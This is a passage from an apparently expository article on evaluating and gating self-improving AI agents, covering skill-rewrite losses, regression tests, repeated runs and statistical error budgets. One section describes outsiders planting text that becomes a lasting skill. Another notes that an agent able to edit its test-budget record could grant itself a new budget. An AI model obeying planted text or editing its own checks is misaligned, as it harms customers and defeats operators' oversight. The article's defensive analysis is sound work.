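On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks ranging from office work to natural science, the average pass rate fell by 14.6 points. About half of the loss came with the first rewrite. One model improved slightly after that rewrite, but after thirty rounds all six models scored 10.3 to 23.0 points below where they started. The skills for two sets of shorter questions, on logic and on medical calculations, lost roughly all their value. On the medical questions, models answered 78.7% correctly with the rewritten skill and 81.1% with no skill.

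To find out why, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic alone, to see what it would say without the expert. They then split the original skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and used a language model to judge which items survived. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten drafts remained, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The rewriting had mostly removed what the expert knew and the model didn't. Such items also rarely came back. Of those lost in the first rewrite on SkillsBench, 6% were present again after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

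The $5 fee is the kind of item that would disappear, because a model can guess that a shop charges for late cancellations but not the amount or the two-hour limit. Guo and colleagues also ran their experiment on the written policies of an airline and a retail service, where the losses were far larger than on SkillsBench. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 66% of the items missing from its own drafts, but its pass rate still fell from 72.6% to 18.9%, so a few missing rules may be enough to fail most customers.

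The researchers then put back into the rewritten text either the lost items that had appeared in none of the model's drafts ("expert-only") or the other lost items. The table gives pass rates in percent, and its first three rows are averages over the six models.

| Test | Original | After 30 rewrites | Expert-only items restored | Other lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 30.1 |
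| Logic questions | 86.2 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| Medical calculations | 89.7 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Service policies, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 23.2 |
| Service policies, GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.6 | 18.9 | 37.8 | 19.5 |

On SkillsBench, restoring just the expert-only items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points. Restoring everything recovered 10.2, so which text is restored matters more than how much. The remaining gap may come from material that the rewriting added.

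A second model reviewing a shortened skill might not notice what the first had deleted, because models tend to leave out the same things. On SkillsBench, an item missing from one model's drafts was also missing from another's 82% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if the omissions were unrelated. To catch deletions, the reviewer needs to see the original skill or failures from real runs.

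Guo and colleagues used the same comparison to build SkillDiff, a method that does not change the expert's text. It tags each item in that text that appears in none of the model's ten drafts, and adds a request that the agent follow the tagged items as written. The average pass rate on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points, and individual models gained between 1.1 and 12.6 points. The smaller gains mean little on their own, since 1.1 points is one task out of 87, but all six models improved.

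Most skills won't go through thirty blind rewrites, but the damage after just one is a good reason to tie each edit to an observed failure and leave the rest of the file alone. Test scores offer only partial protection, because a rewrite can pass every test and still drop a rule that no test covered. Guo and colleagues cite ACE, an earlier system whose developers found that rewriting lost detail even with feedback and switched to incremental updates.

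Keeping every expert rule forever doesn't work either. Soatto (2026), in *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, compared skills before and after changes in their environment. After the changes, some skills that had been useful gave results more than 10 percentage points worse than using no skill. His remedy replays checks from earlier successful runs, repairs the parts of the skill that conflict with the new results, and tests the repair. This raised accuracy by up to 67 points compared with keeping the outdated skill. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether an odd rule is one the shop still needs or one it has abandoned.

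### Mistaken feedback, private data and planted text

Traces are better evidence than a model's own opinion, but the feedback in them can be misleading, as it was for the service agent whose memory linked refunds to good ratings. A customer who correctly receives $28 may complain, and a system that treated the complaint as evidence of a mistake would learn to waive the fee.

Ignoring customers would also be a mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback from real conversations raised the rate at which models resolved problems by 16% to 27%. Where a model had failed to improve without the feedback, a strong model acting as judge often couldn't tell which answer was the corrected one. More samples may not make up for a poor judge. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method for retiring bad skills that becomes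 unreliable once the judge's false-positive rate passes a threshold, however many samples it gets. For the refund agent, it seems sensible to read the trace when a customer complains, then label it according to the written policy.

Private data raises a different problem, and the quotation rule may make it worse, since a quotation from the cancelled order could include the order number. If such a detail gets into the skill, the agent may load it while serving another customer. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) measured leakage from skills built from a person's conversations to imitate that person. The strongest sanitizing reduced the personal information in the skills by 14.1% and a measure of what the agent revealed in its answers by 7.2%. A refund skill has much less reason to contain personal details, but the result suggests that sanitizing should not be the only safeguard.

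*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes the filters in Zep Agent Skills, an existing product. The product scans candidate skills for details of particular cases and draws only on data from one namespace, a separate section of the store. If someone deletes the source data, the product also removes the skills that depend on that data from search. Without this step, a customer's details could survive in a skill after the company had erased the original conversation. Scanning the finished skill cannot protect data that has already gone to an outside model for labeling or evaluation.

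Outsiders can also plant text that turns into instructions. Anyone can write to a support agent, and *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) shows that planted text can become part of a lasting skill if it recurs across runs. The paper recommends checking the origin and relevance of evidence before it goes into a skill. The quotation rule can't stop this, because the planted words are in the trace.

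One bad skill can also affect later ones, because Skill Optimization, like many such systems, reads the agent's existing skills when it plans new ones. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) argues that contamination spreads this way, and proposes a staged gate with increasingly strict checks before a skill enters the agent's live context. Deleting the first bad skill later would not remove the skills it had influenced. The survey on skill evaluation also warns that repeated updates may quietly remove safety rules, and calls for audits that cover a skill's whole history. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve a series of small cuts without noticing that together they removed the refund limit.

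## Regression tests that compare versions case by case

Suppose the current version of the refund agent handles 800 of 1,000 test cases correctly and a candidate handles 820. The candidate may have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 100, and the totals don't show which. If it broke 100 and the tests resemble live traffic, the candidate would mishandle one in eight of the requests that the current version handles correctly.

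Ordinary software testing deals with this by comparing versions case by case, and Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, applies the same idea to agents. A regression is a pass-to-fail change, and a fix is a fail-to-pass change. Each has a rate:

regression rate = pass-to-fail cases / cases the current version passes

fix rate = fail-to-pass cases / cases the current version fails

The candidate with 120 fixes and 100 regressions has a fix rate of 60% and a regression rate of 12.5%. The change in the average reflects only the difference between the two counts, (120 − 100)/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

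### AgentDevel: one candidate per round

Many self-improvement methods generate many variants and keep the one with the best score. Zhang's system, AgentDevel, keeps a single line of versions and produces one candidate per round, so each regression can probably be traced to a single change.

A round begins with the current version attempting a set of development tasks. If a program can grade the result, for example with a unit test or a format check, the program decides whether the case passes. Otherwise, a language model acting as critic decides. The critic reviews every case, including those a program has graded. It is given the grading criteria, the trace and any result from the program, but not the agent's prompt, code or the inner workings of its tools. It reports only the symptom, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order, and later stages work out the cause and the repair.

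A coding agent then writes and runs a script that counts the symptoms across all the traces, finds the patterns that tend to trigger them and picks out examples. A reviewer can rerun the script and check its counts, which is harder with a model's written summary. AgentDevel uses this diagnosis to write one candidate, along with a note of the symptoms it should fix. The candidate may change prompts, code and tool wrappers together.

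The gate runs the candidate on the same development tasks and compares the two versions. It checks the regressions, the fixes and the hit rate, which measures how well the fixes match the symptoms in the note. The table shows seven of the eleven rounds on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark that emphasizes reproducible results.

| Round | Fixed | Broken | Regression rate | Hit rate | Decision |
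|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.74 | Accepted |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.78 | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | 0.41 | Rejected |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.86 | Accepted |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | 0.52 | Rejected |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.92 | Accepted |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.67 | Rejected |

Round 3 fixed more cases than any other round, and a rule based on the average would have accepted it. But it also broke 28 cases, and its low hit rate suggests that many of its fixes were accidental. Round 11 had the same regression rate as round 6, but its candidate fixed only two cases and broke three. So the gate weighs regressions against fixes instead of applying a single cut-off, and Zhang sets no universal thresholds.

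### What happened without the gate

Zhang removed parts of the system in turn and tested the resulting versions on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The test score comes from held-out tasks, and everything else in the table comes from the development tasks.

| Setting | Test score | Development pass rate | Fixed | Broken | Regression rate | Bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
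| Full system | 34.2 | 78.5 | 214 | 18 | 3.1% | 0 |
| No case-by-case gate | 35.0 | 81.0 | 230 | 95 | 14.8% | 4 |
| No diagnostic scripts | 31.8 | 74.0 | 150 | 22 | 3.9% | 0 |
| Critic sees the agent's design | 32.5 | 83.5 | 205 | 40 | 6.7% | 0 |

Without the gate, the final test score was slightly higher (35.0 instead of 34.2), although the releases had broken 95 cases instead of 18. A team that watched only the score would have seen no reason to keep the gate. The 0.8-point difference means little, because Zhang's main results give the full system 35.5 on the same benchmark, 1.3 points above its score in this comparison.

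The absence of bad releases is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang counts a release as bad if its regressions exceed a preset limit, and the gate is designed to reject such candidates, so a count near zero is almost automatic. Zhang also counted regressions only on the development tasks, whose failures had shaped the candidates. The held-out tasks were scored once, at the end, without a count of regressions, so the experiment doesn't show how many unfamiliar tasks the gate kept from regressing.

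Microsoft's November 2026 release workflow for Foundry gates promotion on a separate held-out regression suite. A candidate meant to improve quality has to preserve the scores in existing task categories, pass every critical safety and business check, and stay within limits on cost and response time. Gating on a separate suite is better, but a category score is an average, so it can hide regressions within the category. Microsoft also warns that changing the grader's prompt can shift scores even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed, so both versions of the agent need the same grader.

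### Regressions in an agent that hasn't changed

Zhang describes no repeated runs, which matters because a model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose an unchanged agent passes each of 100 cases with probability 0.95, independently on each run. A case looks like a regression if the agent passes it on the first run and fails it on the second. The expected number of such cases is

100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75

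So comparing the agent with itself on 100 cases shows, on average, about five regressions and five fixes. The chance of no regressions is (1 − 0.0475)^100, or less than 1%. A gate that ran each version once and tolerated no regressions would nearly always reject an identical copy of the live agent.

The number depends on how the unreliability is spread. If the agent always passes 90 of the cases and passes the other 10 half the time, its average is still 95%, but the expected number of false regressions falls to 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, all from those ten cases. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five runs of one unchanged coding agent on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 points every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used a mid-range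 model because it would expose such variation, so a stronger agent might be steadier. Case-by-case comparison still needs more care than comparing averages, because random changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average but show up separately in a list of cases.

Even the average can be misleading. In a much larger experiment, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to fix. They ran each configuration ten times and collected 60,000 traces in total. The scores of the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, a gap at least as large as many published improvements.

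Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), didn't remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model chooses, and a small change early on can alter everything after it. In one example, two runs at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. The agent then decided to search for a particular class in the first run, and to look through the source code more broadly in the second. It put its fix in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but succeeded in the second.

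By comparison, AgentDevel's figures on StableToolBench look unusually steady. Its regression rates imply about 700 passing cases, and each accepted candidate broke two to five of them. The benchmark's emphasis on reproducibility may explain this. But without reruns of the unchanged version, we can't tell how many of the 28 regressions in round 3 were real.

### Repeated runs

Running each case several times reduces false regressions. If the agent passes a case with probability 0.95 and the gate takes the majority result of three runs, the case fails only 0.7% of the time. The expected number of false regressions over 100 such cases falls from 4.75 to about 0.7. Repetition does little for a case that the agent passes half the time, because the majority is as unpredictable as a single run. It can also hide a real regression. If a candidate lowers the chance of a correct refund from 95% to 70%,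 the majority of three runs will still be a pass 78% of the time.

Reporting the share of successful runs keeps that information. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Pass@5 may be the useful number for a programmer who can discard failed attempts. A refund agent usually gets one attempt per customer, and a paid refund is hard to take back, so pass^5 is closer to what its operator needs to know.

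A gate that uses repeated runs can also report that the evidence is inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds this as a third verdict alongside pass and fail. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the result is inconclusive, because its true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 79%. The same 90% success rate is still inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200. When comparing two versions, the gate reports a regression only if the drop in success rate is both unlikely to be chance and large enough to matter.

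The number of runs that each version needs on one case is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p is the current version's pass rate and q is the candidate's. The constants a and b depend on the error rates the team accepts. They are 1.645 and 1.282 if the gate may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and miss a real drop 10% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes 215 runs of each version. Because the difference is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

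Few teams can afford this for every case. Bhardwaj's cost estimate assumes only 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 runs for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 for each complex run on a leading model, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Stopping a test once the evidence is strong enough cut the cost by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Larger suites also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 unchanged cases produce about five. Bhardwaj therefore applies a stricter standard to larger suites, which makes real regressions harder to confirm.

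An approach that takes fewer runs is to test every case once or twice, then rerun only the cases whose results changed, on both versions. If five cases changed, running each one ten more times on both versions adds 100 runs. Doing the same for a full suite of 100 cases would add 2,000. This approach identifies most of the false regressions but misses any case that got worse and happened to pass the first time, so it suits minor cases better than those where a mistake costs money.

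### Comparing the two versions on the same tasks

Some tasks are harder than others, which adds noise when the two versions face different tasks. A paired comparison gives both versions the same tasks and averages the differences between their results on each task.

Comparing versions case by case also shows where a gain comes from. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 over five tasks, but by 0.300 on one of them. That task alone adds 0.06 to the average, so the leader was slightly behind on average across the other four. The author reran both configurations three times and combined the three results for each task into one score. This left five differences to analyze instead of fifteen, because rerunning a task measures it more accurately but doesn't show whether the gain extends to other tasks.

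*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the opposite way to allocate test runs, with 52 runs per pairing on a single task and a continuous score for the finished work instead of pass or fail. This can reveal a small difference on that task, but a gate for a refund agent also has to cover many kinds of request.

For pass-or-fail results, a simple check is to compare the numbers of fixes and regressions. If neither version is better, each changed result is equally likely to be a fix or a regression. Round 3 of AgentDevel had 42 fixes and 28 regressions. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so even the improvement in the average was uncertain. Round 1 had 38 fixes and four regressions, a split very unlikely to occur by chance.

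Some tests can avoid the model's randomness altogether by replaying its recorded replies. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the model's replies and the tools' results during a failed run. A later test replays a chosen part of the record and runs the rest live with the new code. Chawla and Koul tried this on six failures, with a simulated model, and then deliberately damaged the safeguards around the tools. The tests caught every damaged version that let the unsafe action through, while tests that replayed everything caught none, because the altered code never ran. For the refund agent, such a test could check that the payment code blocks a second refund on the same order. This method wouldn't work for testing a new prompt, because the recorded replies came from the old one.

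### Other rules for accepting a candidate

Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FinSkillOps*, use a stricter gate than AgentDevel for an agent that answers questions about companies' financial filings. The agent's model stays fixed, and it improves by gaining written skills, such as one for matching figures to the right fiscal year. If S is the current set of skills and S′ the set with a new or revised skill s′, the gate requires all of the following:

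Accuracy(S′) > Accuracy(S) on the kind of question the skill is for

Regressions(S′, S) = 0 on a protected suite

False activations(s′) = 0 on questions outside the skill's scope

The protected suite had 120 questions, 90 that the agent had previously answered correctly and 30 high-risk cases. The third condition covers a problem that an ordinary regression test can miss. For example, if a skill for late cancellations also loads when a customer complains about a cold meal, the answer may still be right today, but an irrelevant instruction is now influencing it.

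Over twelve rounds, the system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. On a separate set of 200 questions, the share of answers that weren't fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5%. This improvement can't all be attributed to the gate, because Ma and colleagues also changed the diagnosis step and the rules for loading skills during the study. Passing the protected suite also didn't guarantee improvement elsewhere. After round 4, which promoted a skill, the number of faulty answers among the 200 rose from 33 to 34, though a difference of one answer could easily be noise.

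In a separate experiment, they removed the regression check. The skills accepted without it improved more on their own target questions, but they caused three regressions, and the average score on 114 test questions was 4.32 out of 5 instead of 4.55. The plausible range for that difference is 0.05 to 0.41. On two public benchmarks, the check's advantage was smaller and the range included zero. These ranges reflect variation between questions but not between runs. Still, the in-house result differs from Zhang's, where the gate seemed to lower the score by a fraction of a point, so a regression check doesn't have to reduce average quality to improve reliability.

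A gate can test whether a new skill works before testing whether it breaks anything else. *SkillFoundry* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds skills for scientific work from sources such as software documentation and papers. It first checks that a skill runs as described, using artificial data if the real resources are expensive or unreliable. It then compares an agent that has the skill with one that doesn't, and revises the skill if the advantage is weak or inconsistent. A final review removes duplicates. The comparison is useful because a skill can run correctly and still make an agent worse, as some outdated skills did in Soatto's experiments. But it doesn't test whether the new skill interferes with tasks outside its purpose.

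The resulting library of 286 skills raised a coding agent's scores on five of the six datasets in a scientific benchmark. Some of these gains are very small. A rise from 64.7% to 76.5% on one dataset is two more tasks out of 17, and a rise from 40.0% to 46.7% on another is one more out of 15. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their internal tests don't fully capture a skill's practical usefulness.

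Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, sets fixed minimum standards instead of comparing versions. A build of a marketing assistant must achieve:

- at least 80% task success
- at least 90% preservation of context in research conversations
- a response time under 15 seconds for 95% of requests
- at least 95% on safety tests
- source citations in at least 80% of the answers that need them

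If a build meets every standard, the decision is "promote". If it misses one narrowly, the decision is "hold", and engineers investigate. If any result falls below 70% of its target, the decision is "rollback", which here means rejecting the build before release.

In 38 test runs, the gate promoted 36 times, rejected twice, and never held. Both rejected runs had a task success rate of 100%, but the assistant had cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. A gate based on task success and response time would have accepted both, so measuring the requirements separately clearly helped. However, fixed standards can miss regressions. Between two consecutive runs on 106 tests, task success fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, a net loss of six cases, and the gate still promoted the build because the rate was well above the required 80%. Fixed standards are useful as absolute limits, but they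 can't replace a comparison with the current version.

### What a zero-regression rule refuses

In AgentDevel's eleven rounds on StableToolBench, each of the eight accepted candidates broke at least two cases. Together they fixed 142 cases and broke 25, counting a case again each time it changed, and the agent's score on the benchmark rose from 54.0% to 73.5%. A zero-regression rule would have rejected all eight, so with the same candidates the score wouldn't have improved at all.

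The rule did less harm in the study by Ma and colleagues, where it applied to 120 chosen cases. Only five of the 27 unpromoted proposals explicitly failed the regression check. The others had different problems, such as being redundant, bringing too little benefit or loading at the wrong times. Some of the five refusals were plainly right. One rejected skill stopped the agent from combining rows of a table, which some valid questions require. Another split simple questions into so many parts that the agent searched for the wrong material.

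A third refusal is harder to judge. In round 9, the gate refused a skill for combining evidence from several passages because it broke one protected case, although it reduced errors on its target questions from eight to five. A revised version passed the regression check in round 10 but loaded inconsistently. In round 12, after an improvement to the diagnosis step, the gate promoted a new version that reduced the errors from eight to two without breaking anything. The agent went three rounds without a partial fix before getting a better one. If the single regression in round 9 was noise, the delay prevented no real regression.

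Such delays become more likely as a suite grows, and teams usually add a case after each incident. Even if an agent passes every case 99% of the time, an identical copy has a 37% chance of showing no regressions on 100 cases, and about a 5% chance on 300. A zero-regression rule therefore works best on a short list of cases where a failure would be serious, such as paying the same refund twice, with enough repeated runs to confirm each result. On other cases, allowing a small number of regressions, weighed against the fixes, lets more useful changes through. Someone also has to read the confirmed regressions, because the test may be wrong. If the shop raises its late-cancellation fee from $5 to $6, a candidate that correctly refunds $27 on a $33 order will fail a test whose correct answer is still set to $28.

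## How much evidence repeated promotion needs

A gate that makes few mistakes on single decisions will still make some over a long series. Suppose a program proposes 20 new refund skills, none better than the current one, and the gate wrongly accepts such a candidate 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A program that drafts one skill a night reaches that point in three weeks. Each false improvement then becomes the current version, so the next candidate only has to beat that version.

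### From proof to an error budget

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 2003, avoids this by requiring a formal proof before each change to its own code. The proof must show that the change would be more useful than continuing as before, which includes searching for other changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the design can handle chance, since the program's model of the world may contain probabilities. But an adequate model and a proof are hard to get for a complex learning system. For example, nobody can write down axioms that predict how a language model with a new refund skill will answer a customer whose meal arrived cold.

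The usual alternative is to test the candidate and accept some risk of error. Many gates also allow a small loss, because showing that a minor change is strictly better takes a lot of testing. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon examined this practice in 2021 for updates to medical prediction software. As Wu and colleagues recount, they studied "bio-creep", the decline that occurs when each update only has to be not much worse than an approved version. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates that each lose 0.9 points lower an agent's score from 90% to 81%, even though every update passes. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed early version would reveal the decline.

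Wu and colleagues require a strict improvement and limit the chance of ever getting one wrong. In their Statistical Gödel Machine, a statistical test replaces the proof. A false acceptance means accepting a candidate whose true average score is no higher than the current version's, so a useless change counts as an error even if it does no harm. Test number k gets an allowance αₖ, the highest chance of a false acceptance that the test may have. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

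P(any false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

provided the allowances add up to no more than the total budget δ. One suitable choice is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighboring terms cancel and the infinite series adds up to δ. With a budget of 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. A team that knows it will run at most 20 tests can instead give each one 0.0025. Either way, the 64% in the opening example falls to 5% or less.

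The union bound doesn't need the tests to be independent, so later candidates can build on earlier ones, but each test has to be valid given everything that came before it. The team must fix the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule before drawing the test cases, and must record the allowance before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their allowances, and restarting the software can't reset the count. An agent that could edit this record could give itself a new budget, so the record belongs in the protected layer. Preliminary screening on development tasks uses none of the budget, because only confirmation tests use an allowance.

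The guarantee covers the average score on the declared tasks. A candidate could raise that average and still refund an order a hundred times in one conversation out of ten thousand. The guarantee also no longer holds if the live tasks start to differ from the test tasks.

### The number of runs

A smaller allowance requires more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired runs that is always enough:

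n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the candidate's true gain and β is the chance of missing it. Each pair is one run of each version on the same newly drawn task. The table applies the formula to a gain of five percentage points, a budget of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The last column gives a rougher estimate for a test that compares how many pass-or-fail cases the candidate fixes with how many it breaks, assuming it fixes 8% of all cases and breaks 3%.

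| Test | Allowance | Pairs that always suffice | Estimate for 8% fixed, 3% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 8,100 | 340 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 740 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 18,200 | 1,200 |

The formula requires so many runs because it allows for a candidate that changes nearly every result. Most candidates leave most results unchanged, and a test that uses this fact needs far fewer runs. If a complex run costs $5 to $15, as Bhardwaj estimates, the first test would cost $81,000 to $243,000 by the general formula and $3,400 to $10,200 by the rougher estimate.

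In both columns, the number of pairs needed grows slowly with the number of earlier tests. By the general formula, the hundredth test needs little more than twice as many pairs as the first. The size of the gain matters much more. A one-point gain needs 25 times as many pairs as a five-point gain, or about 203,000 pairs for the first test. A team can save money by combining several small improvements into one candidate, but a regression is then harder to trace to its cause.

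### What the error budget bought in simulations

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a problem small enough that every right answer was known. A program had to compute 36 integrals to within a set error and could choose among seven levels of precision. In each of 40 rounds, it proposed a different level, which was quickly screened on eight test pairs. One policy adopted whatever passed the screen. The others also required a confirmation test with up to 1,024 pairs, using either a constant 5% allowance or the shrinking allowances. The table covers 2,000 simulated runs with the looser of two error tolerances.

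| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final tasks solved | Test pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shrinking allowances | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Screening alone was too weak, and every run with a false acceptance included at least one change that made the program worse. The error budget prevented this but took 8.9 times as many evaluations. The ordinary 5% test did just as well with fewer evaluations, so the improvement came from having a proper confirmation test at all. With the stricter tolerance, even screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two policies.

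In a second simulation, which mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false acceptance with the constant 5% test, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. Almost all of the difference came from useless changes that did no damage. But the budget also blocked real improvements. When the largest available gain was small, the program accepted an average of 0.32 helpful changes per run under the budget and 1.30 under the constant test. The budget seems worthwhile where any false acceptance is disruptive, perhaps because staff have to retrain or a regulator has to be told. For a skill file that an operator can restore in a minute, a constant, fairly strict test may be better.

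Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a real image classifier, though for only two tests. The first candidate gained 11.9 points over 25,000 paired draws, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development, but the gate rejected it because in confirmation there were 401 draws where only the candidate was right and 405 where only its parent was. In a later check on separate images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points ahead. Each confirmation took about half a minute to compute. An agent that needs several minutes per conversation would take months to complete 25,000 pairs, or 50,000 conversations, unless many ran in parallel.

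### Tests that stay valid under repeated checking

The calculations so far mostly assume the team chooses the number of runs in advance. In practice, people look at results as they come in. If 100 cases are inconclusive and the team adds another 100 before testing again, a useless candidate gets a second chance to pass by luck. With enough chances, the real error rate climbs well above the stated 5%.

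An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate however often someone checks it and whenever they stop. One version works like a series of bets that the candidate is better. The gate starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each pair by

1 + λX

where X is 1 for a fix, −1 for a regression and 0 if both versions get the same result. With λ = 0.2, a fix multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a regression by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the capital doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α. So the gate can check after every pair and accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first test and 2,200 for the tenth. Starting from 1, it would take 21 fixes without a regression to reach 40, and 43 to reach 2,200.

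The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can find. With a bet of 0.2, one fix and one regression together leave 0.96 of the capital, so frequent regressions reduce it even when fixes are somewhat more common. In the second simulation, where every result was a win or a loss, this bet tended to lose capital on any candidate with a true gain below about 10 points. A candidate with exactly that gain had a 29% chance of passing at the constant 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the tenth allowance. A better test would have improved the chance at the tenth allowance, but Wu and colleagues calculated that no test limited to 512 results could have raised it above 14.6%.

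Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds such tests into an agent architecture called SEA. Each decision produces a certificate that records the outcome and the error budget used, so an auditor can check later how the budget was used. The arithmetic behind the budget also needs checking. One plausible schedule, δ/[2k ln²(k + 1)], adds up to about 1.69 times the intended budget, which raises an intended 5% error limit to 8.5%, and nothing in the software would show the mistake. SEA uses a corrected schedule.

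The separate tests in SEA rest on established proofs, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combined gate is safe when the agent writes the proposals and each accepted edit changes the data it meets next. The rule also accepts candidates that may be slightly worse, within a set tolerance, so bio-creep could return. The live coding experiments ran without this gate because it took too long, so they don't show how well it works in practice.

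### Weighing fixes against possible losses

AgentDevel's gate weighed fixes against regressions case by case, with no set ratio for how many fixes offset a regression. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives such a ratio. The work comes from the group behind MOSS, whose trials covered only the tasks that had gone wrong.

Let Z be the share of live runs in which the current version fails. Let L be the amount that better results on failed tasks add to the overall average score, and let d be the most by which the candidate changes the average task that used to work. A task that fails half the time counts half toward each group. In the worst case, every change to the working tasks is a loss, so the candidate is certain to be better overall if

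L > (1 − Z) × d

If the refund agent fails 20% of the time and d is five percentage points, the possible loss is 0.8 × 5, or 4 points. The candidate then has to fix more than one in five of the failures to add more than 4 points to the average. Since a gate has only estimates of these numbers, the rule subtracts a margin of error from the gain, adds margins to the possible loss, and accepts the candidate only if the gain is still larger.

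With the same d, this caution stops the rule from accepting any candidate once the agent reaches about 95.2% on a pass-or-fail score, or 93.3% if measurement error takes up another two points. For example, an agent that succeeds 96% of the time can gain at most 4 points, but the rule sets aside 4.8 points for possible losses, so it rejects even a candidate that fixes every failure and breaks nothing.

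The second rule from Cai and colleagues can get past this ceiling. It measures how much the particular candidate loses on working tasks, then subtracts that loss plus a margin of error instead of the full allowance. A candidate that breaks nothing can then pass at 96%. But as scores approach 100%, the remaining gains shrink, so the measurement error must shrink too. At a fixed failure rate, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs needed in the worst case. In the design that Cai and colleagues analyze, it roughly quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task.

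They also tested how often a strict gate rejects good candidates. A model proposed 288 changes to a harness that solved data-science programming problems. To pass, a change had to add at least 5 points through the failed tasks and change the working ones by no more than 50 points on average. With 48 validation tasks, the gate could confirm that only two changes met this target. On separate tasks, with three new runs of each version, 95 appeared to meet it.

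That second figure is uncertain, since three runs per task leave a lot of noise. Meeting the target didn't guarantee an overall improvement, because the limit on changes to working tasks was so loose. But the gate refused at least one useful candidate. It had estimated the candidate's contribution from failed tasks at 14.6 points, with a lower bound of 3.8, and refused it because the bound was under 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. When an agent stops improving, the cause may be a small test set, in which case a better generator of candidates wouldn't help.

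### Using the same test set many times

Fresh test cases are expensive, so teams reuse old ones. Wu and colleagues show that if the gate draws cases at random from a fixed pool for each frozen candidate, the test remains valid, but only for performance on that pool. For example, a refund agent could really improve on 1,000 stored cases without improving on any others.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give conditions under which the result extends to new cases from the same source. Their rule is also known as "Two-Gate", the name that Cai and colleagues use for the first of their own rules, but the two have little in common. The one from Wang and colleagues says nothing about regressions. It requires

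1. that the error rate on the validation set fall by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the possible measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having
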